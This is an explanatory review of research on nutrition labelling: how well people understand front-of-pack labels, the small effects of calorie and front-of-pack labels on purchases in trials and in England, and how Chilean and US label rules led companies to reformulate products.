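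The effects of labels on understanding and choice are easiest to compare when a study measures both in the same people. Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2020), in *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers*, asked 12,391 people in 12 European countries which product they would buy, then asked them to rank the set. Nutri-Score again led clearly on ranking, with an odds ratio of 3.23 against Reference Intakes. The labels differed less in their effect on choice, and Nutri-Score led only slightly. About half of the participants came from the earlier 12-country study, so this result on understanding is only partly independent of the earlier one. Participants did not pay for or eat anything, whereas a trial in French supermarkets recorded real purchases.

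Taste may explain part of the gap between understanding and choice. Many people assume that healthy food tastes worse, and Ikonen and colleagues found that interpretive labels lowered the expected tastiness of healthy products in particular. Health logos and manufacturers' claims accounted for most of this effect. A shopper who learns from a label that a soup is healthy may therefore expect it to taste worse and decide not to buy it.

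### What a simple label hides

A favourable mark on one attribute can make a whole product seem healthy, an effect researchers call a health halo. For example, a shopper may see a logo on sweets that have less sugar than other sweets and conclude that they are good for her. Ikonen and colleagues found that health claims raised both the perceived healthiness of indulgent foods and people's intention to buy them. The correlation with buying was 0.14, larger than most of the effects of labels on healthy choices.

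More surprisingly, labels with plain figures and traffic lights also made indulgent foods seem slightly healthier. Ikonen and colleagues suggest that people may expect a chocolate bar to be even worse than it is, and may correct that impression when they see the label. The studies they pooled do not show whether this or a halo effect explains the result. Negative marks can also affect how people judge the whole food, since a single warning or red light made otherwise healthy foods seem less healthy.

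An overall grade avoids drawing attention to one nutrient, but it hides how much each nutrient contributed. Suppose a grading scheme gives penalty points for sugar, saturated fat and salt, and 10 points make a C. A soup with 1 point for sugar, 1 for saturated fat and 8 for salt gets a C, and so does a cereal bar with 6, 4 and 0. The difference in salt matters to a shopper with high blood pressure, but the grade doesn't show it. She could check the nutrition panel, but Ikonen and colleagues found that interpretive front labels tend to draw attention away from it, though for overall ratings that finding rests on a single study.

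Supporters of grades argue that shoppers have to combine the nutrients somehow, and that most would struggle to do it in a supermarket aisle. Egnell and colleagues point out that labels with only numbers are hard work to understand, and that people with less education understand them least. A grade weights the nutrients the same way for every product and lets people compare several products at a glance. The detail is still on the back for anyone who needs it.

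The pattern of use gives this argument some support. Bhawra, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) surveyed 21,586 adults in five countries about their use of food labels and tested them with a version of the ice-cream questions. People who scored well reported using the nutrition panel more than people who scored badly. The reverse was true of front-of-pack labels, which the survey covered in Australia, Britain and Mexico. People tend to exaggerate in self-reports like these, but the results suggest that simple labels reach people whom the panel does not.

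The defence is strongest for shoppers who have no special dietary needs and want the healthier of two similar pizzas. It is weaker for people who need one particular figure because of a medical condition. As a compromise, Ikonen and colleagues suggest showing traffic lights for single nutrients alongside one for the whole product.

### The proposed American label

FDA's proposed front-of-pack box also combines formats, giving a percentage and a word for each of three nutrients, but it has no overall grade. The proposed rule, *Food Labeling* (2025), describes the box as a quick guide for consumers, including those who know little about nutrition. The box would go in the top third of the front of the pack, according to *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. FDA left out calories and decided against a label listing only the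 nutrients rated "High".

The FDA based its proposed front-of-package label on a 2023 experiment with nearly 10,000 American adults. The experiment compared three types of label to find which let people judge a product's healthfulness fastest and most accurately (VendingMarketWatch, *FDA proposes front-of-package nutritional labels*). The FDA reported that a black-and-white box with the percent Daily Value best helped participants identify healthier foods.

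This result seems at odds with some earlier research. Rothman's team had suggested dropping the percentages, and Egnell and colleagues had partly credited colour for Nutri-Score's success. Percentages may be easier to understand when a word beside them shows whether they are high, and the task may have favoured the box because both covered the same three nutrients. The experiment tested whether people could identify healthier food, and the pooled studies give little reason to expect an equally large change in what they buy.

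The box also doesn't solve the problem of serving sizes. If a serving of crisps has 12% of the Daily Value for sodium, the box shows "Med", but someone who eats two servings gets 24%, which would count as "High".

The proposal may still change. In June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he wanted to overhaul front-of-pack labelling once the government had defined ultra-processed food. The new approach could include a traffic-light system (Crawford, 2026, *FDA ultra-processed food definition could reshape front-of-pack labels*). Congress may also intervene. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Cory Booker introduced a bill that summer to overhaul food labels (Beach, 2026, *Bill would require transparent nutrition information on food labels*).

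As of early December 2026, the FDA had still not finalized the rule. Under the proposal, companies with at least $10 million in annual food sales would have three years from the rule's effective date to add the box, and smaller companies would have four. Even if the FDA adopted the rule unchanged now, most American packs would not have to carry the box until about 2030.

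## Do labels change what people buy and eat?

Labels change what people buy, but only slightly. In randomised trials, calorie counts on menus and packs cut the calories people chose by about 2%. In French supermarkets, the best of four front-of-pack labels improved the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by 2.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same four labels had about 17 times as much effect in a laboratory.

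### Calorie labels

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, has pooled the evidence on calorie labels twice. The newer review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), covers 25 studies, 18 of them randomised trials. Most of the others compared purchases before and after a restaurant chain, shop or city introduced labels. All 25 measured what people actually selected or ate, and 16 took place in restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets.

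Clarke and colleagues could pool 16 trials of what people chose. Because the trials involved different kinds of meal, they expressed the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much meals vary around the average. Labels reduced the calories chosen by 0.06 standard deviations. From British diet surveys, Clarke and colleagues assumed an average meal of 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185, which gives

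0.06 × 185 ≈ 11 calories, and 11 ÷ 600 ≈ 1.8%

Eleven calories is about two thirds of a teaspoon of sugar. The earlier review, Cochrane's *Nutritional labelling to promote healthier consumption and purchasing of food or drinks* (2018), reported a much larger figure.

| Review | Outcome | Change in a 600-calorie meal | 95% confidence interval | Trials (people) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
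| 2025 | Calories chosen | 11 fewer (1.8%) | 6 to 15 fewer | 16 (9,850) | High |
| 2025 | Calories eaten | 35 fewer (5.9%) | 9 to 61 fewer | 8 (2,134) | Low |
| 2018 | Calories bought in restaurants | 47 fewer (7.8%) | 15 to 78 fewer | 3 (1,877) | Low |
| 2018 | Calories eaten | 50 fewer (8.3%) | 104 fewer to 4 more | 8 (1,705) | Low |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. For calories chosen, the 2025 interval is 1.0% to 2.5%. The reviewers rated this result as high certainty, which means they think further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in it. For calories eaten, the interval is 1.5% to 10.2%, and they expect further research to change the estimate.

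In the 2025 figures, labels had a larger effect on eating than on choosing. This may be partly because people leave some food on the plate, but it probably has more to do with where the studies took place. All eight trials of eating were in laboratories, though some of these imitated a real setting, and each lasted less than a day. Among the trials of choice, the effect was 0.29 standard deviations (54 calories) in ordinary laboratories and 0.05 (9 calories) in restaurants and shops. Only two of the pooled trials were in ordinary laboratories, so that contrast could be chance. Still, the 1.8% effect on choosing is probably a better guide to what labels do outside the laboratory than the 5.9% effect on eating.

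Studies without random assignment mostly found effects in the same direction, but their results vary more. In New York coffee shops, the average purchase had 14 fewer calories after the city required labels. In the year after a British supermarket chain put calories on the front of its own-brand biscuits, soft drinks and cereals, shoppers bought 9.5% fewer calories from those products. Clarke and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from these non-randomized studies as very low, partly because other things may have changed at the same time as the labels.

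### Why the estimate shrank

The estimated effect on purchases fell between 2018 and 2025 because new trials were added, not because labels became less effective. The 2018 figure came from three restaurant trials. Researchers later ran bigger ones, including trials in workplace cafeterias and supermarkets. Of the 19 comparisons behind the 2025 figure, 16 were new. These carried about 95% of the weight, since pooling gives more weight to trials with more precise results.

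Better-run trials also tended to find smaller effects. Clarke and colleagues judged seven trials to be at low risk of bias, partly because their researchers had published analysis plans in advance. The average effect was about 9 calories in those seven trials and about 22 in the rest. The intervals of the two reviews meet only at 15 calories, the smallest effect consistent with the 2018 data and the largest consistent with the newer data.

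The 2025 review is based on a full search that ended on 2 August 2021. Clarke and colleagues searched again in September 2023 and found one more eligible study and four possible ones. They left these out of the calculations but thought them very unlikely to alter the result for calories chosen. The review does not cover England's menu rule, which took effect in 2022.

### The French supermarket trial

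In 2016 the French government was considering four front-of-pack labels for approval, and the health authorities asked a group of researchers to find out which worked best in real shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment. The researchers drew 60 supermarkets at random from 174 belonging to three chains, making sure poorer areas were well represented. Each label was used in ten shops, and the other 20 shops had none.

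Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, covering bread, pastries, tinned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizza. Leaflets and signs in the aisles explained the label. The trial ran for ten weeks, but some products got their stickers only in the fifth week, so Dubois and colleagues analysed weeks five to ten. This also left out the first weeks, when shoppers might have tried things out of curiosity.

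Loyalty cards recorded the purchases of 171,827 shoppers. Dubois and colleagues measured how these purchases had changed since the same weeks of 2015, and whether the change differed between shops with labels and shops without them. A national shift in taste between the two years would have affected both groups of shops and cancelled out.

They also interviewed shoppers in 20 of the shops before and during the trial. They asked the shoppers to rank three products by nutritional quality, first using the nutrition panel and later, in the shops with labels, using the label.

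| Label | What it shows | Noticed labels | Ranked correctly with panel, then with label | Purchases of the healthiest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A to E | 48% | 56%, then 89% | +14% |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Red, amber or green for each nutrient | 31% | 61%, then 28% | +8% |
| SENS | One of four coloured triangles, with advice on how often to eat the food | 46% | 65%, then 79% | No clear change |
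| Nutri-Repère | Amounts and percentages, with blue bars | 37% | 61%, then 21% | No clear change |

Nutri-Score raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%. It had no clear effect on purchases of the middle third, the least healthy third, or products without a label. (The 8% for Nutri-Couleurs is less certain than the 14%.)

Dubois and colleagues judged the whole basket with a British score that runs from −15 for the best food to 40 for the worst. With Nutri-Score, the average for labelled products improved by 0.142 points from 5.61, or 2.5%. If the label did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The percentage is only a loose guide because the scale extends below zero. The improvement was 0.02 standard deviations of the scores across products. Even this may slightly overstate Nutri-Score's effect, since its designers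 adapted its grades from the same British score.

Shoppers seem to have added healthy products without giving up less healthy ones, and other studies of Nutri-Score found something similar. *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation*, a 2022 review, describes a trial with 484 people in a university cafeteria. Customers who had information about the Nutri-Score were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item, but they bought no fewer unhealthy items and more calories overall. In the shopping experiment in *Labels Affect Food Choices, but in What Ways?*, people who saw labels of any kind bought about seven more products than people who saw none. Most of the extra products were healthy, but together they added about 1,700 calories. The average quality of what people buy can therefore improve while the total amount of food goes up. In the French supermarkets,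 the number of purchases rose only slightly with Nutri-Score, and that too could be due to chance.

Nutri-Score's effect was largest for fresh prepared foods, which vary most in nutritional quality, and absent for bread, which varies least. A label can help only if there is a better product to switch to. The spread in quality accounted for 90% of the differences in effect across the four categories, but four are too few to establish a rule.

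The interviews also show that people's purchases were only loosely related to how well they understood the labels. With Nutri-Score, nearly nine in ten shoppers could rank the products, but what they bought barely changed. SENS helped people rank products but had no measurable effect on what they bought. Nutri-Couleurs made people worse at ranking products but still came second for purchases of healthy products.

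### Why laboratory effects are larger

Crosetto and colleagues tested the same four labels in a French laboratory experiment and used the same score, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Dubois and colleagues compare the two sets of results. The figures below are improvements in the average score of the basket.

| Label | Laboratory | Supermarkets | Laboratory effect as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
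| Nutri-Score | 2.65 | 0.142 | 19 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 1.40 | 0.115 | 12 |
| Nutri-Repère | 1.02 | 0.024 | 43 |
| SENS | 0.81 | 0.062 | 13 |

Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both settings, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82. The laboratory results were therefore quite a good guide to which label would work best, though they matched the size of its effect very poorly.

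A likely cause of this gap is that the experiment drew attention to the labels. Participants in the laboratory shopped from a catalogue once without labels and then, unexpectedly, a second time with them. Because only the labels had changed, participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. People also tend to choose food differently when they know someone is watching. Two common explanations for such gaps, hypothetical choices and a tiny range of products, don't apply here, because participants had to buy some of what they picked and the catalogue contained 290 products.

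Labels were also less common in the supermarkets, because manufacturers could refuse to take part. Only about a third of the products in the four categories carried one, whereas every product in the second catalogue did. The supermarket figures also cover several weeks of shopping, long enough for people to return to old habits.

Hypothetical choices probably do inflate the results of other experiments, because people can choose healthier food without having to pay for it or eat it. In *Impact of Different Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels on Consumer Purchasing Intentions*, 11,981 people filled a shopping cart without buying anything. A five-colour label, the forerunner of Nutri-Score, improved the average score by 0.62 points, more than four times the supermarket result.

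A narrow choice has a similar effect. *A systematic review, and meta-analyses, of the impact of health-related claims* (2017) pooled 17 studies in which people saw the same product with and without a health claim. The claim raised the odds that people would choose or eat the product by 75%, but it was the only difference between the options. In a shop, people also consider price, brand, flavour and what their children will eat. Natural experiments, in which researchers study a change they did not make themselves, found smaller effects.

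Inflated estimates matter because governments may rely on them. Dubois and colleagues cite a simulation that used the laboratory figures and estimated that Nutri-Score would prevent about 7,680 deaths in France, or 3.4% of deaths from diet-related chronic diseases. They suggest rerunning the simulation with the supermarket figures.

### Do restaurant calorie counts keep working?

Years of sales records might show whether people eventually stop noticing a label, which a trial lasting a few weeks cannot. In *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals*, Petimar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied 104 restaurants in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi that belonged to one fast-food franchise. The franchise put calories on its menus in April 2017, a year before federal law required large chains to do so. The data cover 67 million transactions from April 2015 to April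 2019, averaging nearly 1,500 calories each.

In a study published in 2019, the team had followed the first year after labelling. Purchases fell by 4% and then began to climb back. The longer study puts the initial drop at 54 calories per transaction, followed by a rise of 3.3 calories every four weeks relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the effect would have disappeared in about 15 months:

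54 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 16 periods of four weeks

The national rule took effect in May 2018, and purchases dropped by another 82 calories. By April 2019, the average transaction had 73 fewer calories, or 4.7%, than Petimar and colleagues would have expected without labels. They suggest that publicity, or seeing calorie counts in nearly every chain, may have made customers pay more attention.

Most of the estimated 73-calorie reduction comes from assuming that calories purchased would have kept rising as they had over the previous two years. The actual average fell by only 21 calories, from 1,486 before labelling to 1,465 after the national rule. When Petimar and colleagues used one year of earlier data instead of two, the model estimated an increase of 43 calories by the end of the study. The study had no unlabelled restaurants against which to check either estimate.

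*Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants in a US National Fast Food Chain* (Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues, 2023) compared restaurants with and without labels among 2,329 restaurants of one Mexican-style chain. Customers bought 22 fewer calories per transaction in months 3 to 12 after labelling and 25 fewer in months 13 to 24. This is better evidence that the effect of labels can last for two years, though the effect is smaller than the franchise study suggests.

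A third study shows how easily research can miss an effect of this size. *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald's restaurant menus* used receipts from 2,971 adults, as well as from teenagers and parents, at McDonald's and at five chains without labels. Adults at McDonald's bought 19 fewer calories after labelling, relative to the other chains, but the interval ran from 112 fewer to 75 more. The study found no clear change, but it could not rule out the 25-calorie reduction that Rummo and colleagues found.

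### England's 2022 menu rule

Since 6 April 2022, restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways in England with at least 250 employees have had to show calories on their menus. For *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy consumed*, Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed 6,578 customers at 330 outlets, about half of them in 2021 and half after the rule took effect. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, customers bought an average of 11 more calories than before (interval: 27 fewer to 50 more) and ate 19 more (interval: 15 fewer to 52 more).

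These results are hard to reconcile with the 47-calorie drop in the 2018 review but compatible with the 1.8% drop in the 2025 review, which would be about 18 calories on the average purchase of 1,007 calories. Polden and colleagues had no comparison group, and they did the first interviews soon after England lifted its pandemic restrictions, when people may have been eating out differently.

Their other questions help explain why the average moved so little. The share of customers who noticed calorie information rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Customers also became somewhat better at guessing how many calories they had bought. But the share of all customers who used the information to decide what to order rose only from about 2% to 6%. Suppose that each of those extra users, 4 in every 100 customers, ordered 200 fewer calories. The average would fall by

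0.04 × 200 = 8 calories

That would be a big change for the people who made it, but a survey of this size would probably miss it. Hilda Mulrooney, a nutrition researcher at London Metropolitan University, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at calorie labels in out-of-home food outlets* that the study should not count as evidence that the policy has no effect.

The newest evaluation, *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026), also found no clear change. It used a panel of about 7,500 people in Great Britain who recorded the food they bought away from home. Big chains had put calories on menus across Britain, so the comparison was purchases from independent outlets in Scotland and Wales. Weekly purchases in England fell by an estimated 96 calories per person when the rule began, but the interval ran from 471 fewer to 280 more.

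That interval is far too wide for the study to detect an effect of 1.8%. Kalbus and colleagues put food from outside the home at about 300 calories per person a day, or 2,100 a week, so a 1.8% effect would be about 38 calories a week. They also had to estimate calories for 69% of products from similar items. Because they had only one set of calorie figures for the whole period, they would have missed changes to recipes. The energy content of menus did fall, by 2% on average, according to Public Sector Catering's *Research shows calorie labelling makes small but measurable difference* (2025).

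The two English evaluations count against a large effect on customers, but they cannot tell a small effect from none.

### Who responds?

In Polden and colleagues' interviews, women and people with more education were more likely to notice and use calorie labels. Older people noticed them more than younger people but did not use them more. Polden and colleagues found no sign that the change in calories bought varied with education, age, sex or ethnicity, and Kalbus and colleagues found no reliable difference in purchases between social groups. However, a study that cannot detect a small effect across all participants is unlikely to detect differences in that effect between groups.

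The pooled trials give some reason to suspect that labels have less effect on disadvantaged people. Clarke and colleagues found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, or about 15 calories per meal, among people of high socioeconomic status (mostly those with more education or income). In trials that mixed high and low status, the effect was 0.04, or about 7 calories. If half the people in the mixed trials had high status and responded as strongly as the high-status group did, the other half would not have responded at all. This calculation is rough because the trials differed in other ways and the intervals around the two estimates overlap. None of the pooled trials included only disadvantaged people.

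Evidence from elsewhere on differences between social groups is mixed. In the first year of the American franchise study, purchases climbed back faster at restaurants in lower-income areas. In the French trial of purchasing intentions, the labels worked about equally well in all social groups.

There is little evidence that labels narrow the differences between income groups, and they may widen them slightly. Because the average effects are so small, the gap would grow by about 15 calories per meal even if only better-off people responded.

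### Is a small effect worth having?

Supporters of calorie labels point out that small effects add up. Clarke and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra 24 calories a day was enough to explain a 9-kilogram weight gain over ten years among the English adults who gained the most. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review on calorie labelling and food choices*, Amanda Daley of Loughborough University noted that most people eat three meals a day. At 11 calories a meal, the reduction would be 33 calories a day. Labels are also cheap, apply to everyone who buys the food, and remove no options.

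However, a menu rule would cut intake by much less than 33 calories a day, because people eat most of their meals at home. If food from restaurants and takeaways provides 300 calories a day, a 1.8% reduction is about 5 calories. The reduction in England would be even smaller, because the rule covers only large businesses, which account for roughly half of the sector's turnover. A reduction of 33 calories would require labels to have the same effect on nearly everything people eat, including packaged food that already shows its calories on the back.

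In the same set of comments, Tom Sanders of King's College London doubted that even 35 calories a day would affect weight in the long run, because the body adjusts to small changes. He said that people lose weight only when they cut well over 200 calories a day for a long time. The figure of 24 calories concerns preventing weight gain, so the two claims don't quite contradict each other. Sanders also expected people to grow tired of calorie labels, especially on things they buy regularly. The results from the Mexican-style chain suggest that this doesn't necessarily happen within two years.

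Another objection is that labels may displace other measures. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that measures aimed at individual choice help the food industry present diet as a personal responsibility. Dubois and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which measures that changed behaviour directly, such as smaller portions, encouraged healthier eating more than information did. Labels may also harm some people, including those with eating disorders, but the 2025 review did not assess this.

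This evidence is consistent with using labels as one measure among several, as Clarke and colleagues recommend. Keith Frayn of the University of Oxford added that the real benefit may be larger than the trials show if companies respond by cutting calories from their products. The case for relying on customers' choices alone is much weaker. Kalbus and colleagues cite a model in which England's rule reduced obesity by 0.31% over 20 years, assuming labels cut 47 calories from each meal. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, a cut of 11 calories would reduce obesity by about 0.07%. That may be worth the small cost of printing the numbers, but other policies would have to address almost all of the problem.

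## Do labels change what companies make?

Companies change their products after label rules, especially when the recipe is easy to alter. The clearest cases are trans fat in the United States, and sugar and sodium in Chile. Chile has required black warnings on the least healthy packaged foods since 2016, and the share of best-selling products over its final limits fell from 71% to 53% in about four years. Sweets and biscuits barely changed, and some companies added salt or replaced sugar with sweeteners.

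### Why a label can work with few readers

Reformulation reaches everyone who buys a product, so it can do more than the choices of a few attentive shoppers. Suppose a soup has 900 milligrams of sodium per tin, and a label persuades 3% of its buyers to switch to one with 600. Average sodium across all the buyers falls by

0.03 × 300 = 9 milligrams

If the maker cuts the sodium in its recipe by a tenth instead, the average falls by 90 milligrams, ten times as much.

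The maker may still act because of the 3%, since losing them could cost more than a new recipe. The incentive is strongest near a threshold, as with the ratings in FDA's proposed box, because a tiny change in the soup can remove a warning and win back all the customers it put off. A company may also act before any customer has seen the label. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff suggested that mandatory labels may at first affect manufacturers' decisions more than shoppers' choices.

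### The pooled evidence

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, covering both shoppers and companies, with about two million observations. The studies came from a 2014 search of ten databases. The labels ranged from nutrition panels and menu calories to claims such as "low-sodium".

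| Outcome | Change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers: other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Products: trans fat | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |
| Products: sodium | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |

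The review found no clear effect on how much carbohydrate, protein, saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people consumed. The World Obesity Federation's summary, *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, adds sodium to that list. So the pooled studies show that companies put less sodium in food, but not that shoppers chose less of it.

Labels had no clear effect on the calories, saturated fat, fibre, protein, unsaturated fat, total fat, sugar or cholesterol in products. Few studies had measured these, so this is weak evidence that nothing changed. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, noted in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are additives, which companies can change more easily than fat or calories that come with the ingredients.

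The consumer figures are probably too high. Many of the studies were not randomised, and restaurant studies often covered a single meal. The newer Cochrane review, which pooled only randomised trials, estimated the effect on calories chosen at 1.8%. The trans fat effect would remain even if it were considerably overestimated, though it comes from only three studies. The sodium result is much less certain because its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

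Shangguan and colleagues also found no sign that mandatory labels worked better than voluntary ones, but they had only three or four results on how companies responded, too few to settle the question. A newer review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, covers 39 articles, but 21 of them concern Australia and New Zealand, and only seven concern South America, where warning labels began.

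### Trans fat

Manufacturers used to partly harden vegetable oil to make biscuits and margarine last longer, which produced artificial trans fat. In 2003 the FDA issued a rule requiring them to list trans fat on the nutrition panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Transparency in Food Labeling* (2016) cites the food industry's estimate that it had cut the trans fat in its products by 86% by 2015. Consumption fell by 78% between 2003 and 2012, and a national study found lower levels in the blood of non-Hispanic white adults.

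No trial of shoppers' choices has found an effect close to that size, so most of the fall must have come from changes to the food. The label rule cannot explain all of those changes, because trans fat was also in the news as a cause of heart disease, and New York City banned it from restaurants during the same years. But the rule gave companies a target, because they may print "0 grams" on a label if a serving contains less than half a gram. Companies could replace the hardened oils with others, and few customers could taste the difference.

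### Chile's warning labels

Chile's law requires a black octagon, like a stop sign, on the front of packaged food that exceeds a limit for calories, sugars, sodium or saturated fat. Each octagon names one of these, as in "high in sugars", and a product can carry up to four. The law covers only products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceeded the first calorie limit.

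The government phased in the limits, tightening them twice, so that companies had time to change their recipes. *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law* (Kanter, Reyes and colleagues, 2018) lists the first and last limits, and *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the middle ones.

| Limit | June 2016 | Mid-2018 | Mid-2019 |
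|---|---|---|---|
| Solids, per 100 g: calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Solids: sugars | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Solids: saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Solids: sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
| Liquids, per 100 ml: calories | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Liquids: sugars | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| Liquids: saturated fat | 3 g | 3 g | 3 g |
| Liquids: sodium | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |

The law that introduced the octagons also bars companies from marketing "high in" products to children under 14 and bars schools from selling them. From 2018 it also banned advertisements for them on daytime television. Studies of the whole law therefore cannot isolate the effect of the octagons.

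Taillie and colleagues followed the food purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. They projected the trend from the three years before the law and compared it with actual purchases. To keep the groups comparable, they counted a product as "high in" throughout the study if it exceeded the final limits.

| Change against the projected trend | All products, 2016–18 | All products, 2018–19 | "High in" products, 2018–19 |
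|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | −8.8% | −8.3% | −23.0% |
| Sugar | −17.6% | −20.2% | −36.8% |
| Sodium | −11.6% | −13.8% | −21.9% |
| Saturated fat | −8.6% | −9.6% | −15.7% |

In the second phase, people bought about 52 fewer calories a day from "high in" products and 15 more from other products, a net fall of about 36. Most of this fall came from drinks, as calories from drinks fell by 24.5% and calories from food by 3.8%. Richer and poorer households cut their calories by similar amounts.

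These changes are much larger than any found in a trial of labels, but they depend heavily on the projected trend. Taillie and colleagues report that some results changed when they used a shorter period before the law. *Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing front-of-pack nutrition labeling* reports that an earlier evaluation of the first phase, whose data began only in January 2015, found a 3.5% fall in calories and a 10.2% fall in sugar. Both figures are well below the 2024 estimates for the same phase. The direction of the changes is fairly certain, but their estimated size could be off by half.

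The figures also combine changes in what people buy with changes in what products contain. If a household keeps buying the same yoghurt and the maker takes out a third of the sugar, the household buys less sugar without changing its shopping. The yoghurt may even move out of the "high in" column.

### What Chilean companies changed

Researchers at the University of Chile photographed packs in Santiago supermarkets every summer, so changes in the products can be separated from changes in what people bought. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, found that the share of products over the first limits fell from 51% to 44% within a year. Among milk drinks, the share over the sugar limit fell from 32% to 2%. The results were similar for products on sale both before and after, so companies were changing existing recipes as well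 as launching new products.

Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, extended the work to early 2020 and applied the final limits to every year. The share of best-selling products over at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 63.4%, then 54.5%, then 52.5%. Results differed widely between foods.

| Product group and nutrient | Over the final limit before the law | In early 2020 |
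|---|---|---|
| Yoghurts, sugar | 33% | 0% |
| Breakfast cereals, sugar | 84% | 43% |
| Savoury baked products, sodium | 53% | 12% |
| Sausages, sodium | 98% | 91% |
| Sweet baked products, sugar | 98% | 91% |
| Sweets, sugar | 88% | 84% |

Yoghurt makers followed the limits closely. Before the law, a quarter of yoghurts had at least 13.1 grams of sugar per 100 grams. That was still true in 2017, when the limit was well above that, at 22.5 grams. By early 2020, when the limit was 10 grams, the quarter with the most sugar had at least 9.9 grams.

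The median sodium in sausages fell from 899 milligrams to 789 in 2017, just under the first limit of 800. The limit then dropped to 500 and later to 400, but the median stayed at 790. Sausage makers seem to have made the easy reduction and then accepted the warning. One worry about the law had been that they would put the salt back, but they did not.

Rebolledo and colleagues do not claim that the law caused all of these changes. They had no comparison country, and their main analysis could not separate new recipes from products that entered or left the market. But packaged food in Chile had hardly changed in the years before the law, and it is hard to see what else would have moved so many products to just below the legal limits. The changes in solid food were smaller when they included less popular products. Some of these products came from small firms with three extra years to comply,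 or from foreign firms with little reason to change a recipe for Chile.

### Labels matter most when they bring news

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) examines how much of the change came from shoppers and how much from companies. It covers breakfast cereals during the law's first phase, using the purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. After the law took effect, sales of cereals with warnings fell by an average of 26.4% relative to cereals without them, after adjusting for prices.

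The researchers suspected that a warning would matter only if it told people something new. They asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where cereals had no such labels, to guess the sugar and calories in each cereal. The guesses about sugar were quite good, correlating at 0.76 with the true values, but the guesses about calories correlated at only 0.26.

Among the cereals with warnings, sales of those that people already thought were high in calories dipped and recovered within about six months. Sales of those that people had thought were low in calories fell by around 40% and stayed down. A parent already knows that a chocolate cereal is high in calories, but a warning on a granola she thought was healthy may permanently change what she buys.

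Evidence from other foods supports the same conclusion. Barahona and colleagues cite a separate study in which the warnings reduced demand for cereals but not for chocolates or cookies. *Food Labeling Policies*, a wider study of Chilean food by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, reports that people cut their sugar intake by 9% and their calories by 6%, again with larger changes where the label gave them new information. Most people switched to another product of the same kind rather than giving up that kind of food.

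### Changed choices or changed products?

In 2016, 55 of the 94 cereals were over the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of those were no longer over it, including eight that were right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit dropped below it. Average sugar, weighted by sales before the law, fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%.

Barahona and colleagues built a model to separate these effects. In simplified form, a shopper values a cereal at

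taste − a × price − h × expected sugar and calories

where a and h are the weights she gives to money and health. She doesn't know the true content, so she relies on what she believes, and a warning (or the lack of one) changes that belief. Each company then chooses prices and recipes to maximise its profit, which is the margin on each cereal times the amount sold. Lower sugar or calories raise the cost of production, but dropping below the limit makes sales jump. For the cereals that did so, the model puts the extra cost at 2.8 cents per 100 grams, or 4.4% of the average price.

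The researchers ran the model several times, letting more things change each time. They measured the benefit to shoppers in dollars, based on what the food actually contained rather than what shoppers believed it contained.

| What can change | Average gain per customer per year |
|---|---|
| Only what shoppers choose | $0.27 |
| Choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

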